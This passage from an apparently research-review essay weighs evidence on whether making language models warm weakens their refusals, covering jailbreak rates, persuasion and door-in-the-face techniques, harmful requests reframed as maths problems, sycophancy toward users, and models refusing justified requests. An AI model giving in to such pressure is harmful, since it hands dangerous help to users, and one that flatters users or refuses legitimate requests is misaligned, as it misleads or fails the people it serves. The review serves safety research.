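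If excitement is what weakens refusal, as the arousal results suggest, then training a model to sound excited should weaken its refusals more than training it to sound gentle. The Oxford researchers trained their models on empathetic, reassuring replies, which are more gentle than excited, and those models kept refusing blunt harmful requests. Researchers could test the prediction by rewriting the same conversations in both styles and training a copy of one model on each.

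## Whether a model can be trained to be warm and still refuse

If some training method makes a model warmer without weakening its refusals, then any erosion under other methods is caused by those methods rather than by warmth itself. To show that a method does this, researchers have to measure whether the model sounds warmer, whether it gives any more harmful help than before, and whether it still answers harmless requests. Few have measured all three. The third is necessary because a model that warmly refused every request would pass the first two tests.

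### Blunt users and calm replies

Cheung and Yang propose a remedy: training on conversations with sceptical users who resist social pressure. They argue that warm replies in ordinary chat data are usually compliant, because nothing in the conversation forces the assistant to be warm while holding a limit. A model that learns the warm tone therefore also learns to comply. Including sceptical users should break this association.

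They settled on this idea after a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B. They sorted conversations into ten groups, high or low on each of the Big Five traits, and trained a copy of the model on each group. The copy trained on low agreeableness had the lowest jailbreak rate. They acknowledge that the main experiments reuse this model and the same jailbreak test, so the other three models provide fairer evidence.

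The matched experiment, which used the same public ChatGPT conversations as their generic warmth tuning, went as follows:

1. GPT-4o rewrote each user's message to be sceptical, direct and less accommodating, without changing what the user wanted.
2. GPT-4o then received both versions of the message and the original reply, and wrote a warm, calm reply to the blunt version that would ease any tension.
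3. The researchers trained each model on the resulting pairs.

For example, "Could you help me shorten this cover letter?" might become "This letter is too long. Cut it, and spare me the compliments." The new reply would stay friendly and shorten the letter. Cheung and Yang also trained a "user-only" version, which combined the blunt messages with the original replies. The jailbreak rates were:

| Model | Untuned | Generic warmth | User-only | Paired (blunt user, warm reply) |
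|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7% | 56.3% | 22.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% | 49.0% | 35.7% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 36.0% | 32.3% | 26.7% |

The paired version had a lower jailbreak rate than generic warmth tuning on all four models, and it scored warmer than the untuned model on the GPT-2 measure each time. Cheung and Yang write that it improved both safety measures on every model, but their figures don't support this. The paired versions of SmolLM3 and Qwen were slightly easier to jailbreak than the untuned models. On the red-teaming prompts, the paired version of Qwen gave harmful replies 37.7% of the time, against 32.1% after generic warmth tuning. By their own significance threshold, the paired version beat generic warmth tuning in only three of eight comparisons, two of them on Llama.

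The remedy did better on the mental-health conversations, where it beat generic warmth tuning on both measures for all four models. SmolLM3's jailbreak rate was 8%, about a third of its rate after generic warmth tuning. But Qwen's was 66%, well above its 51% before any tuning.

### What the warm replies cost

The user-only and paired versions had the same blunt users and differed only in the replies, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of warm replies. Adding warm replies raised the jailbreak rate on three of the four models and lowered it on Mistral. Only SmolLM3's increase, from 18.0% to 42.3%, is too large to attribute to sampling error. The other three changes have p-values between about .13 and .16.

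SmolLM3's result raises another problem for the remedy. Cheung and Yang say they needed the warm replies because user-only training left models no warmer than before. That is roughly true of the other three models, but SmolLM3's user-only version scored .036 for warmth, the same as its paired version. For this model, adding the warm replies raised the jailbreak rate by 24 points without measurably increasing warmth.

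Some of that increase may come from the scoring, because the user-only version was trained on unedited ChatGPT replies, which are more likely to contain the stock phrases that the detector counts as refusals.

Another problem is that the instructions GPT-4o received for rewriting the replies differed on safety. One set included directions to "refuse harmful requests when needed" and to avoid sycophantic agreement with unsafe or manipulative framing, while the set for generic warmth included nothing similar. Cheung and Yang describe the safety gains as a side effect of communication style alone, and they say the source conversations contained no harmful requests. If so, the instruction to refuse would rarely have applied, but the instruction about sycophancy could still have affected the reply to any pushy user. A fair test would give GPT-4o the same safety instructions for both kinds of warm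 reply.

Nor is it clear that the blunt users helped, because no version learned from the original messages with the original replies.

The remedy may also have made models evasive. In the published five-turn attack, the paired model never supplies the code, but it opens every reply with nearly the same general description of the security tool, even when the user asks something innocent. Cheung and Yang report a loss of only 1.5 to 3.9 points on a standard test of general knowledge, but they don't report whether the model still answers harmless questions that sound risky. Evasion also makes the jailbreak rate harder to interpret, because a reply that doesn't refuse may still give no harmful help. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), which labels refusal and harm separately, reports that only 62% of one model's non-refusing replies to unsafe prompts were harmful.

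### The evidence from inside the models

Cheung and Yang also looked for their explanation in the models' activations. They computed a warmth direction from emotional and neutral conversations, and a compliance direction from harmful requests that untuned Llama had answered or refused. They then measured the overlap between the two directions with the cosine of the angle between them:

$$|\cos\theta| = \frac{|v_{\text{warm}} \cdot v_{\text{comply}}|}{\lVert v_{\text{warm}}\rVert \, \lVert v_{\text{comply}}\rVert}$$

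The value is 1 when the directions lie along the same line, so that pushing a model toward warmth also moves it along the compliance direction, and 0 when they are unrelated. On their account, generic warmth tuning should increase the overlap and the remedy should reduce it.

| Model | Untuned | Generic warmth | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .846 | .029 | .026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .074 | .037 | .051 |
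| Mistral-7B | .028 | .021 | .020 |
| SmolLM3-3B | .049 | .021 | .017 |

Generic warmth tuning reduced the overlap in all four models, whereas the explanation requires an increase. SmolLM3's overlap fell by more than half while its jailbreak rate rose by nearly 14 points. The paired version had a lower overlap than generic warmth on three models, but the differences are tiny. For Llama, the angle was 88.5 degrees with the paired version and 88.3 with generic warmth. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations would have an average overlap of about .012, so most of these values indicate almost no relationship.

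The compliance direction is also doubtful for the other three models, because the researchers chose its prompts based on what Llama had answered. Cheung and Yang call the evidence exploratory, and it gives almost no support to the idea that the remedy works by separating warmth from compliance.

### Training on warm refusals

A developer could instead write warm refusals and train a model on them. Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) did this in *PsychoSafe* for requests about suicide, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. Each refusal is gently worded, suggests a calming or reflective step, points to outside help and ends with a few supportive words. They taught the style to Qwen3.5-27B in two ways, by fine-tuning the model on about 7,000 examples and by describing the style in a long system prompt.

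They tested both on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests in 44 categories, and on XSTest, which pairs dangerous questions with harmless ones that sound similar:

| | Original model | Supportive-refusal prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench requests answered | 17.1% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Reworded SORRY-Bench requests answered | 25.4% | 19.0% | 0% |
| Dangerous XSTest questions refused | 59.0% | 78.5% | 17.0% |
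| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 13.2% | 24.0% | 3.6% |

The prompt is the best evidence in this group that a model can sound supportive and still refuse firmly. Refusals of dangerous questions rose by 19.5 points and refusals of harmless ones by about 11, so the model became more cautious overall but also slightly better at distinguishing dangerous questions from harmless ones. In the five areas the prompt covered, an AI judge also rated the model's refusals as more relevant to the user's situation.

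The results for fine-tuning are hard to reconcile. The tuned model answered none of the SORRY-Bench requests, yet refused far fewer of the dangerous XSTest questions than the original did. Barmina and colleagues think it learned to refuse only in the five areas it had trained on. But SORRY-Bench also covers many topics outside those areas, so this can't be the whole explanation. The training refusals all derived from 14 handwritten replies, and different AI judges scored the two tests. A vague supportive message that neither helps nor plainly refuses might count as safe on one test and as compliance on the other. Someone would have to read the model's replies to check whether this happened.

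Shi and colleagues provide the comparison that the Oxford and Hong Kong experiments lack. Their three-way test, which mainly concerned accuracy, also included 700 harmful prompts. GPT-4o judged whether each reply contained harmful content. The share of safe replies was:

| Training replies | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 81% | 93% | 90% |
| Original | 84% | 87% | 89% |
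| Warm | 79% | 89% | 86% |
| Tone matched to the task | 87% | 87% | 92% |

Training on warm replies made Llama less safe by 5 points than training on the original replies did. It made DeepSeek less safe by 3 points and Qwen safer by 2. Differences of this size could easily come from the random seed. If warmth itself had a large effect on refusals, the effect should have appeared here.

Shi and colleagues have not shown that keeping warmth out of refusals makes those refusals more reliable. In this table, the version trained to be warm in response to emotional messages and professional in refusals looks better. But when they repeated the comparison with training data closer to their tests, the uniformly warm version was safer than this task-matched one on two of the three models.

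### Character training

Character training aims to change a model's apparent values as well as its manner. Anthropic and OpenAI use forms of it but have not disclosed the full details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version and applied it to three small models.

The training begins with about ten first-person statements that describe a character. A larger model plays that character and answers a set of prompts, and a smaller model learns to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then writes reflections on its new character, holds conversations with itself, and trains on both.

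Among Maiya and colleagues' eleven characters, the "loving" one is gentle and validates feelings, while the "flourishing" one is candid, tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama said only that it couldn't help. The loving version gently suggested healthier approaches, and the flourishing version recommended seeing a healthcare professional about any legitimate medical use. The researchers count all three replies as refusals and say the training changes manner more than content.

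That is only one mild request, and their main experiments include no standard test of harmful requests. They measure whether a model stays in character when a user tells it to stop, which is a different kind of robustness from resisting jailbreaks. The training also reduced Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA, from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and by almost as much with the candid one, although Gemma's rose slightly with both.

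*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests harmful requests on models whose character training included a rule to avoid harm. The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through this later training, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the same kind of model without character training. By the end the rates were about equal, so character training slowed the loss of refusals but didn't prevent it.

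In a third experiment, described in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained models on 66 questionnaire statements about agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. They trained the models to answer "I do not agree with this statement" to statements such as "I insult people", even while altering the models' activations to push them toward agreeing. None of the statements mentioned harmful requests. After this training, Qwen3-8B gave almost no harmful answers on HarmBench, either to direct requests or to five kinds of jailbreak.

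Training a model toward agreeableness, along with two other traits, made it much harder to jailbreak. This doesn't contradict Cheung and Yang, who made the users disagreeable, not the model, but it is evidence against the view that an agreeable model must give in to harmful requests. The improvement may have come mainly from practice at refusing under pressure. The model also refused 66% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 53%. Merzouk and colleagues chose the statements for safety and tested safety, knowledge, arithmetic and factual accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the model sounded any warmer.

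### Rewarding warmth and judgement together

Reinforcement learning lets a developer reward several qualities at once. In a single run, Shi and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for empathy, with extra terms for length and quality. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5 and its rate of safe replies stayed at 92%, but it lost 6 points on factual recall and 6 on honesty under pressure. For future work, they suggest a reward that scores empathy and correctness together.

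The reward formula in *EmoLLM* (2026) adds an emotional score for the whole conversation to scores for the reasoning at each turn, but has no separate term for refusing harm. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply mirrors the user's emotion too closely, and offers its settings only as a theoretical starting point. That penalty wouldn't stop a model from cheerfully answering a harmful request made in a neutral tone.

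The best evidence on rewards comes from a study that varied who gave them. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B using the emotional reactions of simulated users as the reward. They varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from none to half. They then gave the model 500 real posts by people an online community had judged in the wrong.

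The untuned model sided with these posters 34% of the time. Each 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised that rate by about 3 to 4 points, and with none in training the rate stayed at 34% to 36%. Asking for honesty barely helped. The rate rose 11 points for posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made no request.

Training a model on users' feelings therefore need not make it sycophantic, if the users don't reward sycophancy. This supports Cheung and Yang's broader idea that the people in the training conversations matter. The evidence is firmer than theirs because Zhang and colleagues changed only the mix of users. However, scores on a test of emotional skill showed no clear pattern across the trained versions, so it is uncertain how much warmer any of them became. And the experiment measured agreement, not refusal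 of harmful requests.

### Prompts and tone settings

A developer can ask for both warmth and firmness in the system prompt instead of retraining the model. The accuracy-first prompt in *FIGS* shows how one-sided instructions go wrong. In its tests, simulated users press a doubtful view over five messages, and an AI judge scores sycophancy separately from whether the model properly acknowledges the user's feelings. The prompt cut sycophancy from 64.4% to 7.4% of conversations for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

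The models also became colder. In the conversations designed to test acknowledgement, failures rose in all eight models, clearly in five. Gemini's failure rate went from 5.5% to 41.8%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. Anthropic's steering experiments produced a similar trade-off between sycophancy and harshness.

The researchers then wrote a balanced prompt that kept the rules about holding a position but asked for proportionate warmth. On the four models they tried, sycophancy fell by about half or more, to 24.9% for Gemini and 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra, while failures of acknowledgement stayed at or below their original level. The accuracy prompt still reduced sycophancy by 5 to 18 points more. The researchers had tuned the balanced prompt against their own scoring rules, so the result shows what is possible on this test, and the prompt may work less well elsewhere. *FIGS* does not measure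 refusal of harmful requests.

Shi and colleagues tested how models responded to harmful requests under prompts of varying warmth. GPT-4o mini's rate of safe replies rose from 77% under a terse, unemotional prompt to 83% under a lightly friendly one and 88% under one that made emotional connection the highest priority. A prompt that combined warmth with an explicit ban on harmful information scored 87%, no better than extreme warmth alone. Shi and colleagues suggest that the warm prompts drew the model's attention to users' welfare. Llama's scores showed no steady trend, but its highest, 85%, came under the prompt with the explicit ban.

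These results matter for products that let users choose a tone. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI offered ChatGPT users preset styles that included Friendly, Professional, Candid and Quirky. Offering these styles means assuming that users can change the model's tone without changing what it refuses. The results from GPT-4o mini make that plausible for a friendly setting, but OpenAI published GPT-5.1's safety figures by model, not by style. Running the same jailbreak test under every preset would be a simple way to check.

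## How far the human evidence carries over to language models

Experiments on models test warmth directly, but only for the models, personas and requests that researchers happen to choose. The research on people could help predict what happens elsewhere, such as in a long conversation with a companion app. That requires an argument from people to models, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A good mood lowers people's scrutiny of messages.
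2. Warmth tuning, or steering toward a warm emotion, gives a model a state that works like a good mood.
3. Refusing harmful requests depends on scrutiny.

Therefore, warmth lowers a model's resistance to harmful requests.

The step from people to models depends almost entirely on premise 2, because premise 1 is only about people and premise 3 could be true of a model that has nothing like moods. "Works like" also has to mean that the state makes the model examine messages less carefully, not just that it makes the model's wording cheerful.

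### Premise 1: good mood and scrutiny

In experiments by several research teams, happy people distinguished less between strong and weak arguments than other people did. The main objection is that this effect depends on the emotion, since nurturant love, the emotion closest to warmth, seemed to make weak arguments less persuasive. Just telling happy people to pay attention to the arguments also restored their scrutiny.

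The human evidence still supports a cautious version of the premise, that amusement and enthusiasm seem to make people somewhat less careful when they have no particular reason to be careful. This gives more reason to worry about upbeat models than about gentle ones.

### Premise 2: whether a warm model has anything like a good mood

The best case for premise 2 is based on how models are trained and doesn't require them to feel anything. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a model first learns to predict text written by people, whose emotions affect what they say and do. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one, so a model that represents these emotions will predict the text better. When it later writes as a cheerful assistant, it may draw on what it learned about cheerful people, including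 any tendency to leave problems unchallenged.

Nicole Rust's essay in The Transmitter, *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, compares this use of "emotion" with the use of "memory" for a laptop. A laptop's memory stores information for later use, and nobody supposes that the laptop experiences remembering. Emotion in a model could likewise be a pattern that influences its behaviour as an emotion would.

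Some evidence suggests that the human findings carry over to language models. Steering a model toward an emotion can change how often it agrees, cheats or refuses. Emotional text in a prompt can also change a model's behavior. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023) reports that describing anxiety-inducing scenarios to models made some of them more biased on questions involving race and age, and that stronger anxiety produced more bias.

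However, a model can learn only patterns that appear in its training text. The effect of mood on scrutiny is so small that psychologists needed careful experiments to detect it, and ordinary text rarely records both a writer's mood and the quality of the argument the writer has just accepted. Popular beliefs about mood, such as the idea that happy people are easy to fool, are much easier to find in stories than the effect itself. A model might therefore learn an exaggerated version of the human effect, or one that people don't show at all.

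In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotions to short descriptions of morally debatable actions, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one ("Feeling joy, I am buying..."). Seven models rated how acceptable each action was on a scale from 1 to 7. In most models, positive emotions raised the ratings and negative emotions lowered them. The largest average shifts, in Qwen3-8B, were 1.21 points up and 1.15 points down. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted much less. Human raters showed no such systematic shift.

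This shows that models trained on human text can respond to emotion in ways that people don't. It doesn't contradict the research on mood, because the human raters only read about someone else's joy.

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, came closer to inducing a mood in a model. They based their study on a 2008 experiment in which people played a gambling game after researchers had influenced their mood. Players draw repeatedly from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run, while the other two pay $50 a draw and make a profit. In the 2008 experiment, happy people relied more on gut feeling, and their results improved quickly in the early rounds.

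Ho and colleagues had each model write a short scene that would evoke an emotion without naming it, then kept the scene in the conversation as the model's own situation while the model played the game. In most comparisons across four small models, emotion did not significantly affect how well they played. Anger had inconsistent effects. With the same simple set-up, it made Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier, but made GPT-oss-20b try more decks before settling.

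This is probably the most direct evidence against premise 2. The scenes seem to have been emotional enough, since the models rated the happy ones furthest from neutral. But each condition had only 18 runs for each order of the decks, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Learning which deck pays best is also a different skill from noticing that a request is harmful.

### Sounding warm and being in a mood

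Another objection to premise 2 is that sounding warm differs from being in a good mood. An actor can play a cheerful character without becoming less alert, and warmth tuning might likewise change only a model's wording.

Human moods also last. In one of the experiments, a small gift made people more helpful for up to about 20 minutes. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that Claude stores an emotional state in persistent neural activity. The emotion patterns they found tracked the emotion relevant at each point in the text. They add that the model could still follow an emotion by looking back at earlier parts of the conversation, so a cheerful conversation might have a lasting influence that way.

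The timing of a mood matters in people too, since those who became happy only after hearing a message still gave full weight to the quality of its arguments. If warmth mostly affects a model once it starts to write, it might likewise leave the model's reading of the request unaffected. The comparison is imperfect, because a model refers back to the request as it produces each word.

How researchers create a persona can matter more than the persona itself. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models personalities through system prompts and through steering. When a system prompt gave Llama-3.1-8B a highly agreeable and highly conscientious persona, 3.8% of its replies to harmful requests were unsafe. When the researchers steered the same model toward those traits, 81.8% of its replies were unsafe, even after they matched how strongly the two versions expressed the personality.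 Steering had a much smaller effect on the Gemma and Qwen models they tested.

The two methods had different effects, which suggests that agreeableness does not put a model into a single mood-like state. Li and colleagues trace part of the difference to the geometry of Llama's activations, in which the direction for conscientiousness points away from refusal, something theories of human mood would not have predicted.

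### Other human effects in language models

In a study of 126,000 conversations, Meincke and colleagues found that seven well-known persuasion techniques raised models' compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3% on average (cited in Jordan, 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*). They call the pattern "parahuman".

Jordan tested a different technique, in which someone makes a large request, is turned down, and then asks for less. In people, the refusal makes the smaller request more likely to succeed. The models received requests for an opinion on which institution deserved some criticism. The table shows how often they granted the smaller request, alongside the original experiment on people from 1975:

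| | Asked directly | Asked after refusing a larger request |
|---|---|---|
| People (1975) | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

Opus 5 responded much as people do, while the other three models in the table did the opposite. Even in Opus 5, the technique did not work on refusals that Jordan collected from public test sets. Jordan concludes that whether human influence techniques carry over to language models depends on the model family.

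Jordan also found that all nine models became less likely to grant a request when the user had first asked a harmless question and received an answer. One might expect a pleasant exchange to make a person more cooperative, so this result is a reason not to assume that models respond to a good start as people would. It isn't a test of warmth, though, because the first question was neutral rather than friendly.

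Arguments based on mood have the same problem. Even if one model became less careful when it sounded happy, another might not, so researchers would have to test each model family.

### Premise 3: whether refusal depends on scrutiny

Premise 3 is most plausible for borderline requests. Suppose a user wants help getting into a locked phone. She might say that it belonged to her late father and she is settling his estate, or that it is her boyfriend's and he has seemed distant lately. The task is the same, so a model can tell the two cases apart only by examining the reason. A jailbreak that hides a harmful request inside a story also calls for careful reading.

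Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, measured how much a user's reasons affect whether a model refuses. They wrote 1,290 requests for help in getting around a rule. In most of them the user had a good reason, for example because the rule was absurd or the authority behind it was illegitimate. In the control cases the rule was fair. Overall, 18 versions of recent models helped with 24.6% of the justified requests and 4.2% of the controls, so refusals depend to some extent on the user's reasons.

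But the same study provides the main evidence against premise 3. The models refused about three-quarters of the justified requests, and in more than half of those refusals they had discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. The subject of a request also strongly affects whether models refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that models declined 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of requests for specialized advice.

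Even without added warmth, models may not examine arguments the way people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments with records of which arguments had changed people's minds, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility and to whether an argument stayed on topic. Psychologists would call trust in a credible source a shortcut, and if a model already relies on shortcuts, it has less scrutiny for a good mood to reduce.

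The argument also assumes, beyond its three premises, that a model which doesn't examine a request will grant it. An inattentive person may grant a request without thinking, but an inattentive model might refuse anything that looks dangerous. Less scrutiny would then lead to more refusals, including refusals of the woman with her father's phone. The refusals that Pattison and colleagues describe suggest that some models do tend to respond this way.

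### Refusals with and without written reasoning

Whether premise 3 holds may depend on how a model reaches its refusal. When a model answers immediately, its first few words, such as "I can't", often determine whether it refuses. Sun and colleagues were able to make such openings less likely by steering. Warmth could weaken refusals in the same way without affecting scrutiny.

In their results, steering at a strength of 0.10 changed Llama's refusal rate by about 4 points but its accuracy on mathematics problems by no more than 1 point, which supports this explanation. If the steering had made the model more error-prone in general, its mathematics accuracy would probably have fallen more.

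A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so it can weigh a reason and reconsider. This makes its refusals more likely to depend on scrutiny, so premise 3 fits it better. But the reasoning might also correct a careless first impression, much as an instruction to pay attention did for happy people.

The evidence on whether reasoning protects models is mixed. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. When Li and colleagues used prompts to give models personas, two reasoning models replied unsafely to 15% to 18% of harmful requests, while the averages for four ordinary models ranged from 17% to 32%. The models differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The safer reasoning model more often recalled its rules and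 corrected itself, which seemed to matter more than how long it reasoned.

In a closer comparison, Pattison and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning. It helped with 9.7% of justified requests when it reasoned and 9.9% when it did not, so reasoning evidently didn't make it more responsive to good reasons. This is weak evidence about whether reasoning would help a warm model notice when the reasons given for a request are bad.

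### The rival account: accommodation

The main alternative to the mood account comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who suspect that models learned from human writing to associate warm language with not contradicting or disappointing the listener. Warmth tuning would then strengthen both.

This account draws on research on politeness. In their 1987 book *Politeness*, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson argue that people try to protect one another's "face", which includes the wish to be liked and approved of. Contradicting someone threatens their face, so speakers hedge, soften their words or say nothing. White lies serve a similar purpose, as when someone tells a friend that a speech went well, knowing it was dull. In 1984, Camden, Motley and Wilson classified white lies and studied the social motives behind them. Ibrahim and colleagues also mention that accommodation may come from training,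 because people who rate models' replies may reward warmth over correctness when the two conflict.

On the mood account, a warm model goes wrong because it fails to notice that a claim or reason is bad, whereas on the accommodation account it may notice this and go along anyway.

The two accounts also give different roles to the user's emotions. In the Oxford study, the gap in errors between warm and original models was widest when the user was sad. Accommodation explains this easily, because people find it harder to be blunt with a struggling friend. The mood account fits less well. It concerns the mood of whoever receives the message, which in a chat is the model, and a sad message should, if anything, dampen a good mood.

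Accommodation also fits the smaller gap when the user expressed admiration for the model. People find it hard to contradict a powerful boss, and an admiring user is roughly the opposite. But on this account, the gap should also have been larger when the user expressed closeness to the model, and the researchers found no clear difference.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) provides some independent support. All but one of the models tested were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user made it in conversation than when they judged the same dispute as a neutral party. The argument was the same, so the difference seems to come from having to answer the person who made it. But the neutral format may also have encouraged a more careful comparison.

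Neither account fully explains the Oxford results. Warm models made more mistakes than the originals on plain questions with nobody to contradict, which looks more like carelessness than accommodation. But most of them did as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, where carelessness should also have lowered scores. Shi and colleagues found similar losses of accuracy after training on replies with no added warmth, so some of the effect may have another cause.

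Accommodation is also less closely connected to harmful requests than to false beliefs. Research on white lies is mainly about what people say to spare someone's feelings, and giving dangerous help is much more serious. People even use white lies to refuse, as in "I'd love to, but I'm busy that night." *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports that models' refusals typically criticize the request, which threatens the user's wish for approval. An accommodating model could avoid that threat by refusing without criticism.

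### A test that would separate the two accounts

The persuasion experiments suggest a way to tell the accounts apart. Researchers could give a neutral model and a warmth-tuned copy the same borderline requests, each with either a good reason or a poor one. The figures below are invented to show what each account predicts:

| | Complies, good reason | Complies, poor reason | Gap (points) | Ratio of odds |
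|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral model | 60% | 20% | 40 | 6.0 |
| Warm model, if warmth lowers scrutiny | 60% | 55% | 5 | 1.2 |
| Warm model, if warmth brings accommodation | 75% | 35% | 40 | 5.6 |

If warmth lowers scrutiny, the model grants requests with poor reasons almost as often as requests with good ones. If warmth makes the model more accommodating, it grants more requests of both kinds but still responds to the quality of the reason.

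The figures for lower scrutiny are based on the assumption that an inattentive model accepts any reason. If it instead refused whatever looked risky, it might comply with 25% of requests that come with good reasons and 20% of those with poor ones. The gap would still be only 5 points, but the model would have become safer and less useful. The gap therefore indicates whether scrutiny has fallen, but judging whether the model has become more dangerous requires looking at the compliance rate for poor reasons.

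The last column is there because gaps in percentage points can mislead when rates are very high or very low. If a model complies with a share $p$ of requests, its odds of complying are $p/(1-p)$. The column divides the odds for good reasons by the odds for poor ones:

$$\frac{0.60/0.40}{0.20/0.80} = \frac{1.5}{0.25} = 6$$

The choice of measure matters in the results from Pattison and colleagues. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of justified requests and 33.5% of the control cases. That gap of 24.5 points is slightly wider than the average of about 20, but Grok 4's odds ratio was only 2.7, compared with about 7.4 for the average rates across all the models. Grok 4 was more willing to help in general and, by the odds ratio, less discerning.

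Two hundred requests of each kind would be enough to detect differences as big as those in the table. The sampling error in the difference between the two models' gaps would be about 6 or 7 points, while the accounts' predictions differ by 35. A mixture of the two effects would be harder to identify. The researchers should also choose requests that don't involve knowledge that is dangerous on its own. Pattison and colleagues found a gap of 33 points for such requests but only 9 for the rest, and a 9-point gap would leave little room to measure a decline.

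No published study appears to have varied warmth and the quality of reasons together. Saim and Jiang came closest, in a second experiment on claims about what people deserve. In one example, the speaker claimed she was justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner, either because it was their anniversary (the reasonable version) or because she had cheated on him (the unreasonable version). When the researchers added the same emotion to both versions, the models rated the unreasonable one higher in up to 20% of cases.

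A uniform increase in approval could not reverse the order of the ratings, so emotion seems to have weakened the models' ability to tell the claims apart. Random variation in the ratings may explain some of the reversals, however. The result fits lower scrutiny better than accommodation. But the emotion was the user's, and the models were rating claims rather than deciding whether to help.

Researchers could add a condition in which the warm model judges whether *another* assistant should grant the request. A person's good mood carries over to messages from strangers, so a mood-like state should still make the model respond less to the difference between good and poor reasons. Accommodation should largely disappear, because the model would have no user to disappoint. Asking the model to rate the reasons would be less informative. Happy people in the 1990 experiment could still tell strong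 arguments from weak ones when asked directly, so a correct rating would fit both accounts.

No one appears to have tested whether written reasoning restores a warmth-tuned model's resistance. If warmth lowers scrutiny, asking the model to weigh the user's reason before it answers should bring the gap back. If warmth instead makes the model more accommodating, it might write that the reason is poor and help anyway, the reverse of the models that recognized a good reason and still refused. The written reasoning could help distinguish lower scrutiny from accommodation, but it would be only a clue, since models don't always write down what drives their answers.
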